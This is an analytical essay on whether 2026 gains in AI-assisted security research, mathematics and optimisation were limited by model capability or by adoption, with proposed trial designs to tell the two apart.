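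Many of the extra flaws are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had a low severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. METR also cites the security firm VulnCheck, which found that reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers are known to use rose by only 10%. That gap may close, because attackers often take months or years to use a flaw. The low AI shares for Firefox and Microsoft may mean that people used AI without saying so, or that companies spent more on ordinary searches because they feared attackers with AI.

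METR found that mathematics has probably sped up, though the change is hard to measure. Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, averaged 368 in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. More submissions don't necessarily mean more discoveries, so METR also looked at lists of open problems. The mathematician Ben Green has kept a list of 100 since 2018. Mathematicians resolved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By August 2026 they had resolved three more, at least in part, two of them with AI. At the earlier rate, the chance of resolving three or more in those months of 2026 would be about one in nine. METR found no AI solutions on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry.

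The longest list is of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. METR's rough reconstruction shows that solutions rose in 2024, which METR can't explain, and again in 2026, along with a burst of AI solutions. A website may help explain the first rise. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom sorted the problems out on a site whose audience gradually grew, and that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some of those had been solved years earlier, but the site's popularity probably also drew people to the rest.

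The third group of records covers optimisation, or making a program faster or more efficient. METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and only one of its main updates credits a language model. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its last four annual releases. In the nanoGPT contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, five entries credited AI, and they account for little of the total progress.

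One of the seven series has changed since August. It tracks ω, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Between 2010 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the best proven value by 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October, OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that nobody has yet found a case where the new method runs faster in practice. According to therandomarchivist, in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, OpenAI followed this result in November with the exact value of ω. Both results are theorems, so they belong more with the mathematical results than with faster software.

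### Why the fields might differ

METR offers four explanations for the differences. People may have spent far more on running models in some fields than in others. In April, for example, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws. Some fields may be harder for models, relative to people. Companies may keep some discoveries secret, particularly ways to make AI more efficient. Finally, records may be worse in some fields, which would hide an acceleration.

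Secrecy or poor records would make the differences look larger than they are. Unequal spending would suggest that adoption is the limit in the neglected fields, and unequal difficulty would suggest that capability is the limit in the hard ones. METR doesn't choose between the four explanations.

There is some evidence that difficulty matters in optimisation. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked autonomously on a version of the nanoGPT contest. The company measured how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 8%, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol 36%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 82%. Fable 5 ran for much longer than GPT-5.5, but after the first 24 hours it had already closed about 41%, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5. The agent program used to run the model mattered less. Kimi K3 reached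 46% with one program and 52% with another.

None of the 18 models matched the human record. A model that can't match the best people when starting from scratch may still improve on their work occasionally, but it is unlikely to speed up progress. This fits METR's finding of no acceleration. The large gains from one model to the next suggest that better models would help more than heavier use of these 18.

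### Mathematics up to December 2026

Mathematical progress sped up greatly after METR's count. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

An older estimate gives a similar sense of scale. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-known conjectures have been resolved with a half-life of about 100 years, so half of any group should still be open a century later. In half a year, a group of 100 problems should then lose

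100 × (1 − 2<sup>−0.5/100</sup>) ≈ 0.35

of its members. The actual figure of 32 is about ninety times that. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort its half-life, since people remember some conjectures better than others, but no plausible correction would close a gap of this size.

The first problem to be solved was the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. It holds roughly that any function built from polynomials can be reversed if it passes a certain test. According to Fortune (2026), Claude found a counterexample, a function that passes the test but can't be reversed, on the afternoon of the football World Cup final in July. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the function, and others had verified it by the next morning. Not everybody was impressed, including the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who is quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are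 buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* as saying that checking large numbers of polynomials is hard for people but not for machines.

The surge means more because most of the AI results are not counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share was almost the same in the largest batch of results, which OpenAI released on 6 October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems. Counterexamples accounted for 78 of the problems, or 21%. The papers fully solve about 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%.

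One paper in that batch concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs for which it equals zero. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann proposed that all the zeros still in question have a real part of exactly ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edge of the possible region, which gets thinner as the imaginary part grows. The OpenAI paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

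Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a complete proof, made with Claude. He had directed the investigation at first, but TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he did not yet fully understand the mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library said the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. Others have since cut it to 76,000 lines, and mathematicians are beginning to understand it.

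### Why capability seems to have been the limit

Mathematics doesn't need laboratories, so experiments can't have held it back. Journals, universities and funders didn't suddenly start working faster in 2026, so either the models improved or mathematicians began to use them much better.

Most mathematicians seemed to have changed their habits very little. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, from early 2026, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland predicted that AI would have its greatest effect that year through everyday use, which "mostly has not happened yet", rather than by solving big open problems. AI solved big problems anyway. In the summer, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken weeks. He told his followers that most mathematicians didn't realise this was possible, according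 to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

The models had changed a great deal. Early in the year, University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt told the research group Epoch AI that problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for schoolchildren, were a good baseline for the hardest mathematics AI could do. He knew of a few open problems that AI had helped settle. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem Erdős posed in 1946. By the end of July, The Algorithmic Bridge had listed a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old one that had been resolved within a week of each other.

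For most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried for its October results, OpenAI gave its model a single prompt, which included an instruction to solve the problem even if it was "open". Anyone could have typed this into an earlier model, so getting such results in 2025 would have taken little skill if that year's models had been capable of them. Capability was therefore probably the binding constraint on solving famous open problems until some point in 2026.

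The argument is weaker for ordinary papers, because the surge in mathematics submissions could also have come from wider use of the models.

Some of the models' ability also went unused for a time. In August OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of its next model, Astra. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, could also prove one of the ten once someone asked them. Soon afterwards Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Heriot-Watt University, named two more problems he thought AI could attack. A few days later a doctoral student in computational biology sent him a solution to one of them, found with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy*. Adoption was the limit for these problems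 in August, though probably only for a matter of weeks, because Sol was a new model.

### Budgets, insiders and proof checkers

Three other changes in mathematics in 2026 might explain the surge without better models. The first is money, which clearly helped OpenAI's model solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem concerns the equations for flowing fluids and is one of seven with a million-dollar prize. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI kraakt 372 wiskundeproblemen* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working for a hundred years. OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing into the prize problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

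Most of the results were much cheaper. The ten in August would have cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's price. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. That leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI made about 11 attempts for each problem it published on, so if every attempt cost the same, the full cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per published problem. Many mathematics departments could afford that. Spending would explain the results only if an older model with the same budget could have produced them. Running older and newer models on the same problems with the same budget could settle this.

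The second explanation is that the companies have advantages nobody else has, such as unreleased models and staff mathematicians. The unreleased models don't count against the capability argument, because they are better models. The mathematicians might, since few people can guide a model as skillfully as Alpöge did. But people without such help have solved many smaller problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website that an 18-year-old engineering student in France opened on 26 November. Volunteers connect the AI agents they already pay for, which then pick open problems and submit proofs. Within days the site had reported 2,616 solutions.

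Many of these problems are minor ones from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and some proofs answer a question that was mistranslated into Lean. A 16-year-old, Cinna Davis, used GPT-6.2 Astra to assemble a more modest catalogue of 168 proofs, counterexamples and partial solutions, and Lean had verified 87 of them by late November. These examples show that insiders were not necessary for routine open problems. Insiders with strong models produced nearly all the results on the most famous problems, so it is harder to tell how much their guidance mattered there.

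The third explanation is that proof checkers have made verification easier. Without Lean, experts would have had to read 17 million lines to trust the Riemann proof. But Lean had existed for years before 2026 without causing a surge by itself. Not every result depended on it, either. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, and other mathematicians checked the Jacobian counterexample by ordinary algebra. OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers within days, all from the group without Lean proofs, and repaired 14 more.

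Optimisation is a better test of this explanation. A new version of Stockfish plays 20,000 games against a fixed opponent, and a nanoGPT entry is judged on how fast it trains the model. Results are easy to check in both, yet METR found no acceleration in either, so easy checking is not enough. It may still have played a large part indirectly, because AI companies can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. METR suggests that the shift to this kind of training may be why models began to make discoveries. In that case, proof checkers removed a capability limit by making the models more capable.

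Some mathematicians object to measuring progress by the number of problems solved. *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, argues that solved problems are only a proxy for new understanding, which is what matters. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers have stopped ending their papers with open conjectures, for fear that bots will collect them, and that others are rushing papers out before AI gets there first. If understanding is the goal, then counting solved problems greatly overstates the value of answers that no person can follow, and the limit may now be the time that people have to read. This objection doesn't weaken the argument about capability, since the older models didn't provide even the answers.

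### Physics, biology and the rest

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* ranks fields by how much they depend on deduction rather than observation. Pure mathematics depends on deduction most, closely followed by theoretical computer science, which also had a run of major results in the autumn. Physics depends more on observation because it takes an experiment to decide between two theories that both make sense. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in a failed attempt at a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

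Laboratory biology had the same models as mathematics, but no count of biological discoveries has risen as the number of solved conjectures has. AI has made it quicker to design proteins that bind to a target, but laboratories still need weeks to test them. If model capability were the only limit in both fields, they should have sped up together, so biology must have another limit, most likely the experiments.

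But software security doesn't fit well on a scale from deduction to observation. Finding a flaw means trying things on a running program, which is a kind of experiment, but one that takes seconds and that an agent can run unaided. Anthropic says that engineers without security training asked its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning. The fast fields seem to have two things in common. A model can test its own ideas quickly, without waiting for a person or a laboratory, and it is good enough to have ideas worth testing. In August, models don't seem to have been good enough at optimisation to have such ideas.

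### The search for high-rank curves

Models also ran into limits within mathematics. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Some have infinitely many solutions in fractions, and a curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to build nearly all the others. Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high the rank can be, so mathematicians look for curves that break the record. Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) traces the record from at least 24 in 2000 to at least 28 with a curve Noam Elkies found in 2006, and then to at least 29 in 2024.

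On 20 August 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, working with an internal version of Claude, registered a curve of rank at least 30. Three days later they had one of rank at least 31. The prompt, reproduced in Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, contains only a definition, a request for a curve of rank at least 30 with 30 independent points, and a format for the answer. Anyone can check the points, so the result is not in doubt. By mid-October Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li held the record again, at 32, according to theHigherGeometer (2026).

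Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the story in November under a headline about "AI's current limits". The AI-assisted searches, which used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, moved the record by three steps in two months. That is very fast by past standards, but the searches left open whether there is a highest possible rank. The difficulty may lie partly in the size of the search, in which case more computing would help, as well as a better model.

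The October release contains a broader sign of limits, with no published results for more than 3,600 of the roughly 4,000 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't reveal which problems these were. A list would show whether they had something in common, such as needing a new theory, or were simply harder.

### The apple-picking model

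*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, compares possible discoveries to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly, while an AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower ones. Once the agent has picked those, running it for longer achieves almost nothing, and reaching higher apples takes a more capable agent. If this is right, one would expect a model to solve a batch of problems and leave the rest untouched.

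They make four main assumptions. The number of apples is fixed. The agent can reach only a share λ of them, while people can reach all. Both search at random, so each million dollars finds a fixed proportion of the apples still within reach, at a rate *r*<sub>A</sub> for agents and *r*<sub>H</sub> for people. Finally, thinking is the only input, so there are no experiments to wait for. If the spending on agents is *x*<sub>A</sub> and on people *x*<sub>H</sub>, the share of apples still on the tree is

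λ · e<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − λ) · e<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub></sup>.

The first part is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can.

Suppose a field has 100 open problems and an agent can reach 40 of them. Let *r*<sub>A</sub> be 1 and *r*<sub>H</sub> be 0.1, with spending in millions of dollars. The first $1 million spent on the agent solves 40 × (1 − e<sup>−1</sup>), or about 25 problems, while the same amount spent on people solves about 10. After $3 million, the agent has solved 38 problems and people have solved 26. The agent can never solve more than 40, so people catch up at about $5 million and continue to solve more.

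The best plan is to use the agent first and then return to people. The time to switch comes when another dollar would solve as much in either place, which happens at a spending of

*x*<sub>A</sub> = (1/*r*<sub>A</sub>) · ln[λ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>H</sub>) / ((1 − λ)*r*<sub>H</sub>)].

In the example, this is ln 6, or about $1.8 million, and the agent has solved 33 problems by that point. The field then has three ways to spend the next $1.8 million.

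| Next $1.8 million goes to | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|
| More runs of the same agent | 6 |
| People | 11 |
| A new agent that can reach 60 problems | 22 |

Before anyone spent money running the agent, the field was limited by adoption, because 40 problems could be solved just by running it. The field is now limited by capability, because a better AI model would solve almost four times as many problems as more use of the old one. In this model of the field, the two limits alternate. Each new generation of AI creates a backlog of easy discoveries, and the capability limit returns once someone has cleared it.

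As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty thought an agent could improve a well-studied program by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. But a second run would add less, because the first would already have found the easy improvements. After the agent has finished, people keep improving the program at the same proportional rate as before, so an agent that works alone reduces the number of open problems once but doesn't speed up the people working on the rest.

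Work on training small models shows the same pattern. Over two days in March, an agent belonging to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a program and found about 20 that helped, for a gain of about 11%. Karpathy had not found them himself, but most only adjusted settings, and he did not consider them groundbreaking research. In the nanoGPT contest, two AI entries cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, while a new training method devised by people cut it by 21%. Similarly, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that AI had solved the easiest fifty or so Erdős problems and left about six hundred, and that the next big advance in the models might bring a few more within reach.

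The mathematical results since May fit the theory less well, because they came in every month up to December without a visible stall. Cunningham and Shetty expected overall progress to often look smooth, since companies release models and improve the software around them so frequently, and AI also speeds up the people who use it. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both jumps and a smooth rise are consistent with it. Following a single AI model would be a better test. If OpenAI ran its October model on the failed problems again, the theory predicts that it would solve very few more.

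Two of the assumptions also look doubtful for mathematics. One is that people can reach every apple. This may be true in principle, but people had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Cunningham and Shetty do allow for agents that reach higher than people in a second version of the model, where AI improves itself. The other assumption is that the number of apples is fixed. Discoveries often lead to new ones. For example, a week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. If this happens often, picking the low apples makes new ones grow, and a stall would be shorter than the example implies.

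## How to tell a capability limit from an adoption limit

In mathematics, the models changed a lot in 2026 while most mathematicians' habits did not, so it was fairly easy to tell what had been holding the field back. This is harder in most fields, where a laboratory may get a new model, new software and a newly trained student within a few months, and its output afterwards reflects all three. To separate the limits, one has to ask how much a better model adds if people work as before, and how much better use adds if the model stays the same.

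### A trial with four arms

The most direct way to tell a capability limit from an adoption limit is a trial that changes the AI model and the workflow, separately and together. Suppose a funder randomly divides laboratories into four groups and counts the analyses each laboratory finishes per month. In the usual workflow, scientists paste questions into a chat window. In the new one, an agent can access the laboratory's data, programs test its output, and staff have been trained.

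| | Usual workflow | New workflow | Gain from the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| New model | 11 | 18 | 64% |
| Gain from the model | 10% | 50% | |

The new model adds 10% under the usual workflow and 50% under the new one. Two funders could therefore both measure its effect correctly and reach opposite conclusions. One who tested it only in laboratories that hadn't changed how they work would conclude that models hardly matter, while one who tested it only in reorganised laboratories would conclude that they matter enormously.

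For a laboratory with the old model and the usual workflow, adoption is the limit, because a new workflow adds two analyses and a new model adds one. Once the laboratory has changed its workflow, the new model adds six, so capability is the limit unless another change in workflow would add even more. It is impossible to say how much of the total gain of eight analyses is due to the model, because the model adds one if the laboratory upgrades it first and six if the laboratory changes the workflow first.

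If the two gains simply multiplied, the fourth group would finish 10 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 13.2 analyses. The other 4.8 analyses come from combining the two. Agrawal and colleagues expect this kind of effect in science, because in their model better AI helps more when more scientists are expert in using it.

The answer also depends on how large the two changes are. The new model could be one release ahead or three, and the new workflow could require a half-day course or a rebuilt laboratory. A fair comparison would set a year of progress in models against what a laboratory could change in a year. The trial would also have to be large. With equal groups, the standard error for the extra gain from combining the new model and workflow is twice that for the average gain from either one, so measuring the extra gain with the same precision takes four times as many laboratories.

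The funder should count findings as well as analyses. If analyses rose but findings stayed the same in all four groups, the limit would be experiments, funding or review.

### Trials that varied both

Nobody appears to have run this trial with scientists working on their own projects. The closest match is *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), which asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by typing prompts into an image generator. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3. The team then ran each group's prompts through both generators.

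Running the old prompts on the new generator raised the average similarity to the target by 0.0084. Running the new prompts on the old generator raised it by 0.0020, too little to distinguish from zero. Doing both raised it by 0.0164. The remaining 0.0060 or so, more than a third of the total gain, came only from combining the two, though this estimate is imprecise.

Participants learned to write better prompts for DALL-E 3 by trial and error in under half an hour. A laboratory needs far longer to rebuild its workflow, so gains that depend on using a model better would come later. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over the older generator, so badly chosen software can also waste a model's ability.

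In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) had agents convert data from eight published studies of mouse brains into one format for analysis. With Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, only 11 of 48 runs passed every check. They then varied the model, the instructions and the agent program. Newer models (Opus 5 and GPT-5.6) and better instructions each raised scores significantly. A different agent program made no significant difference to Opus and made GPT worse. The best combination, Opus 5 with revised instructions, averaged 91%, but its runs still contained errors.

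Both the model and the way people used it mattered for this task. But the team revised the instructions after studying the agents' failures on the same eight data sets, so the test probably overstates how much good instructions help. The agents also worked alone, so the results don't show how much time a neuroscientist would save.

A longer trial would vary the workflow among researchers who all have AI. AEA RCT Registry's *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026) describes a 24-month study of mainly PhD students and junior female economists, run from KU Leuven and the London School of Economics. One group gets feedback from a general-purpose AI, and the other gets a suite of research tools that gives detailed, structured feedback on papers. The outcomes include papers submitted and published, and the trial is due to end in June 2028.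 It isn't designed to vary the model.

Until a full trial exists, six weaker tests can help.

### Output before and after a release

A new model reaches most users within days, but their habits take months to change. A jump in output within weeks of a release therefore suggests that capability had been the limit. METR used a version of this test when it looked for changes in the trend of its discovery counts.

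A flat line is harder to interpret. In the invented trial, laboratories with the usual workflow gain 10% from the new model. Normal variation in a field's output could easily hide a gain of that size. A later rise is ambiguous too, because it might come from laboratories that have reorganised or from the next model.

Assigning models at random removes much of this doubt. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks to do with one of 13 language models or with none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, better models alone would take more than eight years to double people's speed.

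On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7 for quality, and people with AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong. The strongest models scored above 6 on their own, so people were making the models' answers worse. Adoption was therefore the limit on quality, although better models still made people faster.

Participants had a plain chat window. They earned a bonus for any grade of 5 or more, so they had no financial reason to aim for 7. Scientists usually care more about their results, but a scientist who rewrites a sound analysis to match a first hunch would do the same kind of damage.

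### An old model with new tools

If an old model with new tools can do what used to take a newer model, the old model already had the ability and nobody was using it. For example, *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, a small open model, solved 30.6% of the sub-problems in a scientific programming test when it ran inside a multi-agent framework. A model more than 16 times its size did equally well without the framework.

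Tests of ordinary programming show large gains from changing either the model or the harness, the agent program it runs in. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same harness raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, while changing the harness for GPT-4o raised its score from 23.2% to 38.8%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness. It also reports that on a different test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

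Other studies find that the harness hardly matters. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Jablonka, Krishnan and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the harness for 1.5%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a programming test, the model accounted for 2.7% of the variation and the harness for 0.3%.

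These percentages depend on what the researchers compared. Jablonka and Krishnan's team used three models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, but only two harnesses, both of common designs. The models had more room to differ. A small figure for the harness means that these two harnesses gave similar results, and someone may still build a better one.

An old model's success is therefore stronger evidence than its failure, though a failure is more convincing if the model had a great deal of help. Jablonka and Krishnan's team gave some agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On routine tasks such as machine learning, one or two steps were enough to raise the agents' success rate above its usual level. When the agents had to identify chemicals or work out a molecule's structure, they improved only if they received nearly the whole solution.

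Better software also did little to improve research ideas. On the impact measure in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, human papers scored 0.492, while ideas from two specialised systems, AI Scientist v2 and Co-Scientist, scored 0.412 and 0.424. Among the models, only GPT-5.4 produced ideas that came close to the human papers. Although the measure is rough, this suggests that a better model improves ideas more than better software does.

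### Skilled and typical users

If the best users get much more out of a model than typical users do, some of its ability is going unused. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. Skill at getting answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who improved most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Results varied less when the study gave people concept maps to work with.

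Among scientists, the most skilled AI users may also be better scientists or have more suitable problems, as Schwartz did. Reports of large gains are also unreliable. In METR's survey of technical workers, people who used AI more reported larger gains. METR examined the seven most extreme claims, each of at least a tenfold gain in value. Two of the seven people had public work that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their own speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

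Better models alone can help typical users catch up, so a narrowing gap between users doesn't necessarily mean they have learned anything. In an earlier trial with 300 translators, Merali (2024), also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that the gains from better models were four times as large for less skilled translators.

Training a random selection of typical users would be a better test. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) proposes a similar study after a disappointing 100-minute session in which twelve researchers used AI on tasks. The study would vary training, time and the number of sessions, and some participants would work without AI. If teams' results recover with practice alone, missing software becomes a less likely explanation for the poor results.

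### Free and unlimited access

Giving scientists a good model for free removes the price and much of the paperwork. If their output rises, lack of access was holding them back. If it doesn't, the model may be unable to help, or the scientists may not have found a good way to use it. When Wang and colleagues sent authors free AI feedback, they got only about one extra revision for every 200 papers, which fits either explanation.

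The companies' free programmes attract people who already want the tool. A company with more applicants than places could choose participants by lottery and compare them with the applicants who were not chosen.

With unlimited access, a laboratory can also test whether spending more helps. Suppose it spends ten times its usual AI budget and changes nothing else. If output keeps rising, the model was capable and the laboratory had been using it too little. If output rises briefly and then stalls, as the apple-picking model predicts, the agent has probably solved the problems it can and the laboratory needs a better one.

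### Where unfinished work piles up

In a factory, half-finished goods pile up in front of the slowest machine. Similarly, in a laboratory, a backlog of untested hypotheses suggests that experiments are the slow step, and a backlog of unread agent reports suggests that checking is.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. The researchers stressed how uncertain they were, but guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments take computing time. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computers. With *k* = 900 in the speed-up formula, these guesses imply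 that mental labour takes up between 50% and 95% of the time.

A backlog shows which stage of research is slow, but not why. For example, some of the untested hypotheses that scientists reported to Google may not be worth testing. A slow stage may also have no backlog, because people stop taking on work they can't finish.

When checking an AI's work is slow, the remedy could be a more reliable model or a better way to check. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's work in enough detail for other agents to trace its claims and repeat its analyses. Scientists working with these audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. This gain came from better use of AI, but it may not carry over to other tasks. When Zhang and Branson had agents judge the converted mouse data without an expert's solution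 for comparison, the agents did only slightly better than chance at spotting mistakes.

### Agents working without a scientist

When an agent works alone, its results depend on the model and the software around it, not on a scientist's habits. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. They do much worse on other work.

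An agent's success at a task proves that the model can do it, but METR notes that a simple prompt can hide the expertise people used to choose the problem, train the model and check the solution.

An agent's failure is weaker evidence about its capability than its success, because the agent may need only a little help to succeed. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the project correctly in 36% of attempts. If a scientist corrects half of the errors as they happen, the figure rises to 60%. A test of the agent alone would therefore understate what the model can contribute to a laboratory.

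A more informative test compares the agent alone, the scientist alone and the two together. If the agent alone does better than the two together, as the strongest models did in Merali's trial, the weakness is in how people use it.

### Why the two limits are entangled

All six tests treat the model and its use as separate, but each affects the other. A more reliable model needs less checking, so it fits more easily into a laboratory's work. Improvements in capability then appear as a rise in adoption.

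Scientists also build new workflows only when the models are good enough to justify the effort. Suppose a laboratory needs 200 hours to set up its data, tests and training. If the current model would save it 2 hours a week, it would take 100 weeks to recover that time, and by then better models will have made much of the setup obsolete. If a new model saves 10 hours a week, it would take 20 weeks. Researchers who surveyed laboratories before the new model came out would find few good workflows and might blame scientists' habits, although the weak model was the reason.

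Jahani and colleagues write the quality of the result as

1 − e<sup>−θ*sx*</sup>,

where θ is the model's capability, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort the user puts into the instructions. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the best amount of effort is

*x* = ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*).

When *k* = 0.1, the best amount of effort for a user is zero if θ*s* is 0.1 or less, because the model is too weak for any effort to be worthwhile. It is about 3.5 units when θ*s* is 0.2, and 2.6 units when θ*s* is 0.8. In Jahani and colleagues' formula, the best amount of effort peaks when θ*s* is about 2.7 times *k* and then falls, because a very good model needs less careful handling. Their description, however, has effort rising with capability.

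Patel expects better models to need less work to fit in. If that is right, the new workflow in the four-arm trial should help less with the new model than with the old one. For example, laboratories with the old model might finish 10 analyses under the usual workflow and 14 under the new one, a gain of 40%, while those with the new model might finish 16 and 17, a gain of 6%. Better models would then gradually remove the adoption limit. In the first example, the new workflow becomes more valuable as the model improves, which is closer to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor.

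The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models depend less on their harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested three harnesses with five models on general questions and found that the choice of harness could change a model's accuracy by 28 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness, but on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured one. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found the opposite on programming tasks. A more complex harness helped intermediate DeepSeek models, but the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3 with it and 33.7 with a simple one. Neither study included scientists.

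Knowing when to use a model is also a skill, and it depends on what the model can do. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study of consultants in which AI improved their work on tasks within its ability and harmed it on tasks beyond it. Workers have trouble telling these tasks apart. Each new model changes which tasks AI can do well, so part of what a scientist has learned about the old one goes out of date.

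### Self-selection, delay and falling prices

People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't, and this can bias a comparison in either direction. Scientists whose output is already rising may be more likely to take up AI, which would exaggerate its effect. Keeping tasks that suit AI out of a trial would understate it. In METR's second trial with developers, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR has considered giving every developer the same fixed tasks, which would prevent this but also leave out projects that people take on only because they have AI. A four-arm trial would have a similar problem, since few scientists would agree to keep an old model for a year.

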